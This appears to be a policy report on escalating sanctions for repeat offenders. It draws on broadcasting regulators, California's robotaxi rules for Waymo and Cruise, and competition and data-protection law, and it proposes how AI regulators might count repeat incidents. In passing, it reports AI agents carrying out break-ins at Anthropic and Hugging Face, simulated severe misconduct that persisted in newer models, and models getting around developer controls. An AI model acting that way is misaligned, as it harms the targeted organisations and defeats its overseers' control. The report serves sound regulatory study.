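In 2010, Ofcom used its most severe sanction, license revocation, against two companies under common control, Bang Channels and Bang Media, which ran four adult chat channels. Ofcom's *Notice of Revocation of Licences* (2010) records 48 breaches in 45 programs between March 2009 and August 2010. Most involved the same four rules, and the usual problem was sexual material too explicit for the time of day or for a channel that anyone could watch.

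Ofcom began with guidance, which it gave eight times between April 2009 and January 2010 through emails, letters, meetings and a published note. On 29 July 2010 it fined the companies £157,250 and warned that it would not tolerate further failures. They broke the Code again on 31 July, 3 August and 6 August, and never paid the fine.

On 2 November, Ofcom told the companies that it was minded to revoke their licenses and gave them three weeks to respond. It recorded nine more breaches from the following fortnight. On 19 November it ordered them to stop broadcasting after finding evidence of pornography on an open channel. The channels disappeared from the main satellite program guide and from Freeview, the free digital service, but the companies kept broadcasting by satellite and tried to tell viewers how to retune their receivers.

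The companies said that they had removed the senior staff responsible and that the new managing director would contact Ofcom every two weeks. Ofcom objected that they had given no details of new compliance measures, and it did not think it should have to supervise a broadcaster week by week. On 25 November it revoked all four licenses because it no longer considered the companies fit and proper to hold them. Any further broadcasting would be a criminal offense.

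Bang is a good example of when to stop escalating gradually. By November 2010 the companies had ignored advice, a fine and a direct order, so a larger fine was unlikely to help. Ofcom's pace before that is harder to justify. The fine covered programs from June to November 2009, and Ofcom did not impose it until eight months after the last of them.

### Refusing to renew a license

The French channel C8 could afford its fines and kept breaking the rules. The country's broadcasting regulator fined it €3 million in 2017, after the host Cyril Hanouna humiliated gay men in a live prank, and another €3.5 million in 2023, after he insulted an MP on air. C8's fines eventually totaled about €7.6 million.

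In July 2024 the regulator, by then called Arcom, left C8 off its list of channels to license from 2025. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, upheld the decision in February 2025, and C8 went off the air at the end of that month.

C8's license was about to expire, so Arcom did not have to revoke it. Several applicants were competing for a limited number of frequencies, and Arcom could count C8's record of breaches against it when comparing the applicants. Rejecting an applicant on this basis is easier to defend than closing a channel partway through its license because of its latest offense.

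In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also considers a station's record when its license comes up for renewal. Section 309(k) of the Communications Act requires the FCC to renew the license if the station has served the public interest, the licensee has committed no serious violations, and any other violations do not add up to a "pattern of abuse". The FCC treats violations as a pattern when their number, nature and extent suggest that it cannot rely on the licensee to follow the rules in future. Minor violations can therefore count together, whereas OSHA considers each inspection separately under its severe-violator program.

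The FCC has very rarely refused to renew a station's license under the pattern test. It can renew for a shorter term or attach conditions instead, and it must offer a hearing before refusing. Those are sensible options, but a station that expects renewal whatever it does has little reason to worry about a pattern of minor violations.

### Did the sanctions change anything?

Nobody seems to have done a controlled study of whether escalating sanctions reduce repeated breaches by broadcasters. There are few cases, and regulators choose which programs to investigate, so the evidence is much weaker than for pollution or workplace safety.

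Fines did not stop the worst offenders. Bang broke the rules two days after its fine, and C8 received a larger fine six years after its first large one. But the list includes only broadcasters that reached the last resort, so it leaves out any that behaved better after a fine.

GB News's compliance may have improved. By October 2024, Ofcom had found no further breaches of the two rules and had opened no investigations into the channel's election coverage. Ofcom had not yet imposed the fine, so any effect of enforcement came from the breach decisions and the publicity. The lack of new breach findings and investigations might also reflect less scrutiny. An experienced journalist quoted in The New World said that the channel's interview with Donald Trump in November 2025 could not possibly have complied with the Code.

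Ofcom's fines also do not rise very consistently. Its GB News decision lists 19 earlier sanctions, and three broadcasters appear twice:

| Broadcaster | Earlier fine | Later fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Islam Channel | £30,000 (2007) | £40,000 (2023) |
| Talksport | £20,000 (2008) | £75,000 (2020) |
| Club TV (Peace TV Urdu) | £65,000 (2016) | £200,000 (2020) |

Every later fine was higher in cash terms, but the Islam Channel's was lower after adjusting for inflation. Club TV's second case involved an indirect call to kill people who practice magic, which would have justified a heavy fine even for a first offense. Another company, Baltic Media Alliance, paid only £20,000 for its sixth breach of the impartiality rules in just over five years. Ofcom says it judges each case on its facts and takes the broadcaster's finances into account. That may be fair, but it makes the fine for another breach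 hard to predict.

Escalation was slow in all three of the British cases:

| Case | First relevant breach | Time until fine | Time until final step so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTV | May 2012 | 43 months | 43 months (fine) |
| GB News | March 2023 | 19 months | Almost 45 months (court ruling) |
| Bang | March 2009 | 16 months | 20 months (revocation) |

By the time an AI regulator on this schedule imposed its first fine, the system at fault might no longer exist.

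The threat of revocation was credible against Bang, which was small and openly defiant, but much less so against GB News. Ofcom considered revoking GB News's license but called this disproportionate, because lesser sanctions should be enough to deter future breaches. By that reasoning, a broadcaster that pays its fines and promises to improve is fairly safe from revocation, however often it offends. Braithwaite thought taking a television station off the air was too drastic for almost any offense, but the C8 case suggests a regulator can do it even to a popular channel if the license has an end date.

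### The risk of political misuse

Escalation gives officials a way to build a case against a broadcaster they dislike. They can watch its programs more closely than anyone else's, record breaches they would overlook elsewhere, and use that record to justify a harsher penalty. Vague rules and a broad definition of "repeated" make this easier.

Spiked's *Ofcom's vendetta against GB News has got to stop* (2025) accuses Ofcom of pursuing the channel over a narrow technicality and calls the regulator a serious threat to freedom of speech. Others think Ofcom is too lenient. The New World points out that Nigel Farage, who leads Reform UK, has declared £585,000 in fees from GB News since becoming an MP in 2024. The campaign group Good Law Project is suing Ofcom for refusing to investigate another channel, TalkTV. According to the group's *WIN* (2026), a judge has allowed three of its four grounds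 to go ahead. Criticism from both sides shows that leaving a broadcaster alone is also a political choice, though it does not prove that Ofcom is neutral.

Ofcom relies mostly on procedural safeguards. Under its *Procedures for handling content standards and licensing investigations and sanctions* (2017), different executives make the preliminary and final decisions on whether a program broke the rules. Two senior executives and a non-executive member of Ofcom's Content Board then decide on any sanction, after offering the broadcaster an oral hearing. Ofcom publishes its reasons and must show that any penalty is a proportionate restriction on free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives political speech especially strong protection.

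The courts are probably the most valuable safeguard, because they can overrule Ofcom, as they did in the Rees-Mogg case. They are also the main reason the Sunak case took so long. *A fine old mess* (Stanley, 2026) describes the Sunak case as an example of legal process delaying effective regulation. That is true, but in the Rees-Mogg case the same process stopped Ofcom from enforcing a rule it had misread.

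These safeguards offer less protection against the effects of an investigation itself. GB News said that Labour put its talks with the channel on hold because Ofcom had announced an investigation into the Sunak program. Ofcom rejected this as an excuse, since the channel still had no agreement a week after the broadcast. Still, an investigation could plausibly scare off a guest, and an official who wanted to hurt a broadcaster could do so without ever proving a breach.

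For AI, the objection applies mainly to what chatbots say about politics, religion and other contested subjects. A regulator that repeatedly punished a deployer for its chatbot's political answers could end up deciding which answers millions of people receive. The objection is weak when an agent breaks into a hospital's computers or spends a stranger's money. A regulator could move quickly in those cases and keep for speech cases the slower procedure, in which a court rules before any penalty takes effect.

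## What can regulators do now when an AI deployer's system misbehaves again?

Driverless cars are the clearest example of AI systems whose deployers already face graduated sanctions. A company needs a permit to run them in California, and in April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gained the power to restrict a permit without taking it away. In November it used that power against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars had driven into freeway construction zones again after an attempted fix.

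### When suspension was the only sanction

Before April 2026, the California DMV's only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit. It had acted against just two companies, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

Pony.ai lost its permit after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Federal regulators traced the crash to rounding errors that had made the driving system shut down moments earlier. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately, which the regulators considered a sufficient remedy. The DMV returned the permit by late 2022 but required a safety driver in the car. In effect, the DMV could impose a condition only by taking the permit away first.

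The other company was Cruise, a robotaxi business that General Motors funded. In August 2023, another state agency allowed Cruise to offer rides around the clock. Within days, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one was in a collision with a fire truck. The DMV did not want to stop Cruise from operating altogether, so it arranged a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

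On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise allegedly misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. The DMV took away its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Cruise never got them back, and by early 2025 its robotaxi service had ended.

Halving a fleet should roughly halve the number of blocked streets, but each remaining car is as likely to make a mistake as before. It is unclear whether a stronger response in August would have prevented the October crash, which began with a human driver and involved a different failure. Still, if Cruise had refused to halve its fleet, the DMV would have had to choose between a shutdown and no sanction.

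### The steps available now

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in draft in January 2026 and finalized in April, sets out a wider range of responses.

| Step | When it applies | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law | The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |
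| Request for information | The DMV wants details of an incident | The company normally has 72 hours to answer, and ignoring the request is grounds for suspension |
| Operating restriction | The DMV decides that the problem does not require a full suspension | The DMV can limit the number of cars, the area, the types of road, the weather or the hours, or require a person in the car |
| Suspension or revocation | Grounds include an unreasonable risk of injury and failure to follow the DMV's rules | The company must stop running the affected cars on public roads |

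The earliest date the police could issue notices was almost certainly 1 July 2026, because the DMV did not adopt the rules until the end of April. The law firm Covington gives that date, as does *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, which reported the DMV's announcement. The Assembly's briefing gives 1 January.

A notice is weaker than a traffic ticket. According to the trucking magazine Land Line, critics of the law behind the notices pointed out that it does not specify what happens to a company that receives one or fails to pass one on. The DMV's rules partly answer the second criticism, because failing to follow them is grounds for suspension. On what happens to companies that receive notices, Phil Ting, the legislator who sponsored the law, expected the DMV to use the accumulated notices to decide when to adjust a permit. The notices would therefore serve as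 a record of a company's behavior, and any penalty would come later.

The DMV can skip steps. It normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it can restrict or suspend one immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". A company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime, so an appeal cannot delay the sanction the way it does at OSHA. But the hearing is a weak check on a mistaken order, because it is conducted by the DMV's director or an employee the director appoints.

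Repetition is not on the list of grounds. The rules have no look-back period, no definition of a similar incident and no multiplier for a second offense. They also rely on restrictions instead of fines. The DMV can consider a company's record when judging how dangerous the cars are, but it does not have to treat a second incident more harshly than the first, and a company cannot predict the consequences of a second incident.

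### How the DMV finds out

The new rules also require companies to tell the DMV when their cars stop in traffic and cannot continue. This had become a common problem, but the DMV had learned of these cases only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly briefing. Each report must include how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time. The last item should help identify shared faults, like the one that stranded Waymo cars across San Francisco when a power cut in December 2025 turned off the traffic signals.

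Companies must also report each car's mileage, so the DMV can account for distance driven when it compares incident counts. This matters for Waymo, whose cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

California's DMV used to require companies to report every "disengagement", meaning every time the self-driving system was switched off during testing. Companies now report only takeovers that follow a malfunction. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old count included precautionary and routine interventions and gave little insight into safety. A test driver who took over early to be careful would have made the company's record look worse.

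The reports may still miss a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything or getting stuck, because that doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The DMV would probably hear about it only if a police officer, a worker or someone with a phone noticed.

### School buses in Austin

Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, have repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children, which is illegal there. The timeline comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

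| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| From the start of the 2025–26 school year | Austin's school district reports Waymo cars passing stopped buses |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo informs NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus that is loading students |
| 14 January 2026 | The district reports another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route |
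| 3 March 2026 | The NTSB publishes its preliminary account of the 12 January incident |

A recall of this kind changes the software and can leave the cars on the road. The car in the 12 January incident used the same generation of Waymo's driving system as the recalled cars. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it then sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

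The repeated behavior may have had a different cause this time. If the software caused the earlier violations and the remote assistant caused this one, a software update alone would not have prevented it. A regulator that checked only whether Waymo had installed the update could have concluded that the problem was solved. Either kind of error endangers a child crossing the road, and Waymo is responsible for both. California's new rules cover both, setting training and qualification standards for remote staff as well as requirements for the cars.

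Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which gives some context for Waymo's record, although only Waymo can correct a whole fleet at once.

The bus's cameras recorded vehicles passing its stop arms, so the evidence did not depend on Waymo. But detecting the repeat incident was easier than responding to it. The NTSB was still investigating in March and planned to issue nonbinding safety recommendations.

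### Construction zones in California

California's DMV responded to its own series of Waymo incidents much more forcefully. Waymo had begun offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. The main events of 2026 were as follows:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18 May | Waymo cars drive into active construction zones |
| May | Waymo halts freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami |
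| June | Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 cars over the problem |
| Late July | Waymo starts returning to freeways |
| 5 November | Three Waymo cars enter a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A Waymo car tries to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | The DMV bans Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stops commercial freeway rides everywhere |
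| 17 November | The ban becomes public |

It is unclear how much of the first response was the DMV's doing. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) and Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) both describe the May halt as Waymo's own. The first also says the company resumed after announcing software updates and other improvements. But DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo may have agreed to some limits, as Cruise did in 2023, or the DMV may have ordered them.

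The second response was certainly an order. It applies to both of Waymo's permits, for commercial service and for driverless testing. Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, so the main effect on riders is a slower trip. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to stop the whole service or ask Waymo to leave the freeways voluntarily.

The order also affected service outside California. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance. It would also have been hard to assure Arizona officials that the cars were safe on their freeways while California was calling them an imminent hazard.

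### What counted as the repeat

Groveman said the DMV acted because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones with workers and equipment present. The DMV was therefore comparing incidents by the danger they created. It treated Waymo's cars as a single driver, so nobody had to show that the same car made the mistake twice. It also noted that the November incidents came after corrective action, which answers the objection that Waymo had no chance to fix the fault.

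The DMV did not have to prove a violation. The test of imminent hazard depends on what could happen next, so near misses were enough. According to Waymo, none of the November incidents, at least those on Route 101, caused an injury or a collision. If OSHA's rules had applied, the DMV would first have needed a final ruling on the May incidents, which it might well not have had by November.

The Highway Patrol incident was a different kind of mistake. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to make it slow down. The DMV said this incident contributed to the order, but its finding of a hazard mentions only construction zones. This seems a sensible way to use a related incident that is not a clear repeat, because it can add to the concern without the regulator having to argue that driving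 past a police car is the same mistake as driving into roadworks.

Waymo called the incidents largely isolated. It has some grounds for this because it provides over half a million trips a week. Potter also reports Waymo's claim that it has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Because that figure covers all of Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel, it is a good reason to leave the rest of the service running but weak evidence of how the cars behave around freeway construction crews.

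It matters more whether the summer's updates made incursions less common. Waymo's June recall report described more than a dozen. If only the three cars on Route 101 made incursions after July, the updates may have helped without fully solving the problem. To check, the DMV would need to know how many freeway miles Waymo's cars had driven before and after the updates, and ideally how many construction zones they had passed. Its new rules require each car's total mileage but do not mention a breakdown by type of road.

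Even a much lower statewide rate might not have changed the decision. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests that they shared a fault and that a fourth car arriving there might well have done the same. A lower statewide rate would do little to reassure a construction worker in the closed lane.

### What would lift the ban

The ban has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle. This requirement covers more than the fault that led to the ban, presumably because of the Highway Patrol incident. The DMV will review the evidence and decide, but it has not published a pass mark, such as a maximum number of mistakes in a given number of test drives.

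Waymo can still collect evidence because it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. That makes the ban more useful than a complete shutdown, which would leave the company with only simulations and old data. But the specialists could hide the problem if they take over before anyone can see what the car would have done.

Under the DMV's draft rules, a company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit has to test its cars for at least 25,000 miles and submit an updated argument for their safety. To have a restriction lifted, it only has to submit data describing how it has dealt with the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. A company could therefore find it easier to get back onto freeways after a ban than to get permission for them in the first place. The DMV could prevent this by demanding strong evidence, but the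 rules leave that to its judgment. If one fix has already failed, the DMV could reasonably ask for at least as much testing as it requires from a new applicant.

Freeway service was still suspended on 20 November, according to *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026). The DMV had given no timeline for its review.

### Why the DMV could act so quickly

The DMV imposed the ban six days after the cars entered the closure on Route 101. Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok was still going on after nine months. Ofcom's task is harder, because it has to establish whether X broke the law, while the DMV only had to judge whether the cars were dangerous. But that difference comes from how the rules are written, and a legislature could give an AI regulator a power like the DMV's.

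The DMV's task was also easier because a freeway is easy to define, and a company can keep its cars off freeways without changing the rest of its service. It would be harder to restrict a chatbot that flatters its users in this way, because the fault could appear in almost any conversation. Software agents are somewhere in between. A regulator could bar an agent from making payments or logging in to other organizations' systems, but it could not ban "reckless behavior" without saying what the agent must stop doing.

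Responsibility is simpler for robotaxis as well. Waymo both develops the driving system and runs the service, so it cannot blame a separate provider for a repeat incident. California's rules also cover privately owned cars, but the manufacturer still holds the permit and must tell owners if the DMV suspends it. Owners who did nothing wrong can then lose the use of a feature they paid for. Suspending the manufacturer's permit puts pressure on the company that can repair the software, but it gives an owner who misuses the car no reason to be more careful.

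The EU's AI Act instead divides duties between the provider and the deployer. A hospital can switch off a faulty diagnostic tool but usually can't retrain it. If the tool fails again after the provider has sent an update, a sanction on the hospital alone would punish it for trusting the repair, and the provider would be affected only if it lost the hospital as a customer. California avoids this problem by holding the manufacturer responsible for the driving system wherever it is used.

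## What should count as a repeat incident, and against whom?

Antitrust law shows how much the measured rate of repeat offending depends on the definition. In *99 antitrust problems*, Ratner and Madiraju describe a dispute over cases from 1990 to 2009. One commentator calculated a repeat-offending rate of 18%, but the US Department of Justice replied that the same data contained no repeat offenders under its definition. The Department counts a company only if it was penalized for one violation and then committed another, both in the United States. In practice, the two must also be no more than ten years apart. Some scholars count any second conviction, regardless of where or when the first violation took place.

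The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) argues that true repeat offending is uncommon in the United States, and that many supposed repeats are overlapping conspiracies that a company discloses together once it is under investigation. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases are similar in that they came before any correction.

European law offers two models for a definition. EU competition law, which covers price-fixing and abuse of market power, raises a repeat infringer's fine by a percentage. Data-protection regulators follow fining guidelines from the EDPB, the board on which they all sit. Those guidelines rule out fixed percentages and leave the increase to the regulator's judgment.

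### How serious must an event be?

One option is to count only disasters, which is close to what California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require physical harm. One has a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A repeat-incident rule with that threshold would not escalate sanctions until a second catastrophe.

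The EU's AI Act sets a lower bar. It defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. But lawmakers wrote this definition before they added rules for general-purpose models, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The break-in at Hugging Face might therefore qualify only under the European Commission's nonbinding guidelines, which add serious cybersecurity breaches.

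At the other extreme, a regulator could count every rude reply. That would give it plenty of early warnings, but large deployers would always be repeat offenders, and the regulator would have little time left for the dangerous cases.

LawAI recommends that California list observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls, and require a report whether or not harm results. The alternative is to ask developers whether an incident "materially increased" the risk of catastrophe, which they can't judge with confidence. Observable events would also suit a repeat rule, because a company that can dispute how serious its first incident was can also dispute that the second is a repeat.

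So it makes sense to count each serious incident, including near misses that could easily have caused serious harm, but to count minor incidents only if they become unusually frequent.

### How well proven must it be?

OSHA waits for a final order before it counts an earlier violation, but EU competition law can count one while the decision is still being challenged in court. In November 1994 the European Commission decided that the building materials company Lafarge had broken competition law in the cement industry. Lafarge challenged the decision, and the court did not rule until March 2000. In the meantime, a Lafarge subsidiary took part in a plasterboard cartel that lasted until November 1998. The Commission treated this as a repeat and raised the fine by half, adding €83.2 million for a total of €249.6 million.

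Lafarge objected that the cement decision had not been final during the plasterboard cartel. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2010) rejected this objection. The Commission's decisions are valid until a court annuls them, and ignoring them until appeals end would encourage companies to bring hopeless appeals. If a court does annul the earlier decision, the Commission must amend the later fine without waiting for the company to ask.

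A looser rule would count every reported incident. This would be fast, but anyone can file a report, including a competitor or a user who spent hours provoking the chatbot. It would be better to treat a report as a reason to ask questions, and to count the incident only once the regulator has confirmed it. Confirmation would require the regulator to hear from the company and then find that the event happened and that the system's behavior caused it.

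A fine for the second incident would still require proof of a violation, but the first incident would only need to be evidence that the company knew about the problem. It could therefore raise the later penalty even if nobody has shown it was unlawful. Companies may think this unfair, but the penalty is for failing to act on a known danger, and the danger is the same whether or not the first incident broke the law.

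### Same rule, same harm or same fault?

Comparing incidents by the rule they broke is simple for lawyers but works badly if the rules are broad, as AI rules tend to be. A biased hiring tool and a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice could both fall under a duty to arrange human oversight, though they have little else in common.

EU competition law counts "the same or a similar infringement" as a repeat, and "similar" can be interpreted broadly. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology. MLex reported that the fine included a 60% increase for repeat offending. The press release, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced, refers only to earlier fines for abusing a dominant position. Google's previous large fines concerned its search engine and its Android operating system, so the similarity lay in how it used its market power rather than in the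 product.

Comparing incidents by harm is useful because people outside the company can see the harm. A regulator doesn't need to understand a model to know that two customers lost money. But the same harm can have different causes. For example, after a software recall, a Waymo car passed a school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. One cause can also produce harms that look unrelated.

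The underlying fault matters most, because a repeat rule is meant to find companies that don't correct their mistakes. It is also the hardest to establish. Reed and colleagues point out that there is no reliable information about why an AI agent made a decision, and that the agent's own explanation may be untrue. The company also holds most of the evidence. If the regulator had to prove that incidents shared a cause, it would often lose.

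If two incidents cause the same kind of harm in similar circumstances, the regulator should presume that they share a fault unless the company shows otherwise. The company could do this by recreating both incidents many times, with small variations, and showing that its repair prevents the first kind but has no effect on the second. A narrow patch could produce the same result even if the incidents shared a fault, so the regulator should choose the variations.

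The regulator should also be able to link incidents with different harms if it has evidence of a common cause. If an AI deployer keeps releasing updates without testing them, for example, the resulting incidents have a common cause even if every update fails differently. Under the EDPB's guidelines, regulators must similarly consider earlier infringements on other subjects that a company committed "in the same manner", for example by ignoring its data protection officer. Earlier infringements on the same subject still get the most weight, so if a company is late in answering a customer's request for data, an earlier late answer matters more than an earlier data leak.

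### How far back should the record go?

A short look-back period seems natural for AI because a deployer may replace its model several times in two years, and a retired model's faults may be weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

But the people, training methods and release procedures behind a model usually outlast it. Some of the misconduct in Anthropic's worst break-in persisted in newer models, for example. If the record belonged to the model, a company could also clear it by releasing a new version. LawAI warns of a related gap in SB 53, which requires reports only about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in may have fallen below that threshold. LawAI proposes attaching the reporting duty to the developer, and a repeat rule should likewise attach the record to the company.

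EU competition law sets no maximum period after which an earlier infringement stops counting against a company. In the Lafarge case, the court ruled this lawful but said the Commission must take the elapsed time into account. The law firm Fieldfisher describes two cases involving the glassmaker Saint-Gobain. In one, about car glass, the Commission raised the company's fine by 60% because of decisions that were 10 and 15 years old when the new conduct began. In the other, about flat glass, it ignored the same two decisions, which by then were about 20 years old. Ratner and Madiraju put the EU's look-back period at sixty years, which is hard to reconcile with either the ruling or the flat-glass case.

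The EDPB's guidelines also reject a fixed time limit and instead give older infringements less weight, although some national laws require regulators to disregard or delete old records. This gradual approach avoids treating an incident from 35 months ago completely differently from one 37 months ago. But it makes the consequences hard to predict, which was also a weakness of Ofcom's fines.

For AI, it would be reasonable for each incident to count toward repeat status for a fixed three years, though nobody has evidence that three is better than two or four. Three years would cover several generations of models and allow for slow discovery, since Anthropic took seven months to find one of its break-ins. It would also give rare faults time to reappear, because a small deployer that expects one incident every five years will probably go a year without one whether or not it has repaired anything.

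The look-back period should be measured between the dates the incidents happened, not the dates anyone discovered them. Otherwise a company could benefit from being slow to search its records. Companies must also keep those records for as long as the look-back period. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs is too short. LawAI recommends that developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

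### Does it matter if the company had claimed a fix?

In competition law, a repeat normally means that the company carried on after an authority had found an infringement. Public enforcers defend this by arguing that a company cannot choose between obeying and reoffending until it has been caught. The courts have looked at how much of the conduct came after the first decision. The Lafarge judgment distinguished an earlier steel case, in which most of the infringement predated that decision, from Lafarge's own case, in which its subsidiary continued for four years afterwards. The Commission has sometimes been stricter. According to Fieldfisher, it added 50% to Bayer's fines in two rubber cartels although most of the company's participation came before the decision that made it a repeat offender.

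Under the EDPB's looser guidelines, an earlier infringement counts if a regulator established it before issuing the new decision. So it seems both infringements could happen before the company hears about either. That rule would be bad for AI, where companies discover many incidents in one search.

A recurrence after a claimed fix should weigh more, because the company had a chance to solve the problem and because users may have relied on its announcement. But a company could avoid this by never claiming to have fixed anything, so the regulator should set a deadline for corrective action when it confirms an incident. A later incident would count as a repeat if it came after the company announced a fix or after the deadline, whichever was earlier. For serious incidents the deadline could be hours, because a company can pause or restrict a system long before it can repair it.

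Under the EDPB's guidelines, if a company ignores an earlier order altogether, regulators can treat this as either an aggravating factor or a separate infringement, but should not punish it twice.

A partial fix can greatly reduce incidents and still leave a recurrence almost certain. In Anthropic's simulation, the rate of severe misconduct fell from about 80% to about 30% in newer models. If a fix reduced real incidents by the same proportion, a deployer that used to expect ten in six months would still expect almost four, with a 98% chance of at least one.

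The regulator could ask the company to predict how many incidents will remain after a fix. If the company says none and two happen, either the fix or the company's testing was poor. If it says four and two happen, the fix worked as described. A company would be tempted to predict a high number, but the regulator could then refuse to let it resume full service.

### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose a regulator takes action against any deployer with three incidents in six months. Three deployers use equally safe chatbots, each of which insults a customer about once in every 10 million conversations. In six months they hold 1 million, 10 million and 100 million conversations, so they can expect 0.1, 1 and 10 incidents respectively.

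The actual number will vary by chance. If there are many conversations, each with the same tiny probability of an incident, and one incident doesn't make another more likely, the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution. With λ as the expected number, the probability of exactly *k* incidents is:

P(*k*) = e<sup>−λ</sup> × λ<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

A deployer triggers the rule unless it has zero, one or two incidents, so:

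P(3 or more) = 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) = 1 − e<sup>−λ</sup> × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

For the middle deployer, λ is 1, so the chance of triggering the rule is 1 − 0.368 × 2.5, or about 8%. The same formula gives 0.015% for the small deployer and 99.7% for the large one, although the large deployer's chatbot is no worse than the others'.

The middle deployer is also at risk, with a 57% chance of triggering the rule in at least one of the ten half-year periods over five years. The chance would be higher if the regulator counted incidents over any six consecutive months.

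A rate-based rule would take exposure into account. The regulator could set an allowed rate, here one incident per 10 million conversations, and act only if a deployer has so many incidents that chance would explain them less than 1% of the time. The two rules compare as follows:

| Conversations in six months | Expected incidents at the allowed rate | Chance of triggering the three-incident rule | Incidents needed under the rate rule | Chance of triggering the rate rule by luck | Chance of triggering the rate rule if the chatbot is five times worse |
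| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.015% | 2 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 10 million | 1 | 8% | 5 | 0.4% | 56% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.7% | 19 | 0.7% | Almost 100% |

The rate rule treats safe deployers much more equally, but it is poor at catching unsafe small ones because they have too few incidents in six months to be judged reliably. The regulator could count incidents over a longer period or test the chatbot directly.

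The regulator should also limit the exposure figure to uses in which the fault could have appeared. A count of all conversations would hide a fault that appears only in conversations about medicine, just as Waymo's total mileage is a poor measure of its driving in freeway construction zones. A deployer could even lower its incident rate by adding millions of trivial conversations.

The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, but AI faults often come in bursts. Suppose the small deployer still expects 0.1 incidents, but each fault affects three customers at once. It then has a 3.3% chance of triggering the three-incident rule, about 200 times the earlier figure. The regulator should group incidents from the same burst before applying either rule.

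A reasonable reply is that total harm matters too. Ten people harmed by a chatbot are no better off because 100 million other conversations went well. A company that grows tenfold without becoming safer will harm ten times as many people. Under the EDPB's guidelines, regulators should give an infringement more weight if it affected more people, and may also consider what share of the company's customers it affected, to see whether the problem is systemic.

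There is also an economic reason why the allowed incident rate should fall as a deployer grows. A safeguard that halves incidents would prevent ten a year at the largest of the three deployers and one every ten years at the smallest. If it costs about the same to develop in both cases, the largest deployer has a much better reason to pay for it.

Heavy use of an agent should not excuse serious incidents. A second break-in through the same fault should count as a repeat even if the agent completed a billion tasks in between. Judging deployers by their incident rate is useful mainly for minor incidents, which every large deployer will have.

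### Provider or deployer?

If 50 hospitals use the same diagnostic tool and it makes the same error once at each, a regulator that keeps records only by deployer would see 50 first offenses. But the provider has had the same fault 50 times and may be the only company that can fix it. Regulators therefore need to pool reports about the same model. The EDPB's guidelines already allow one country's data-protection authority to count infringements that another has found.

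Reed and colleagues want regulators to consider how much each company contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. They would still hold the deployer primarily responsible. This makes sense for duties such as switching off a dangerous system, but it makes less sense for a repeat record, which is supposed to identify the company that failed to learn from earlier incidents. Teichmann also relies on control and foreseeability. Developers control a model's design and training, while deployers control who uses it, for what tasks and with what human checks.

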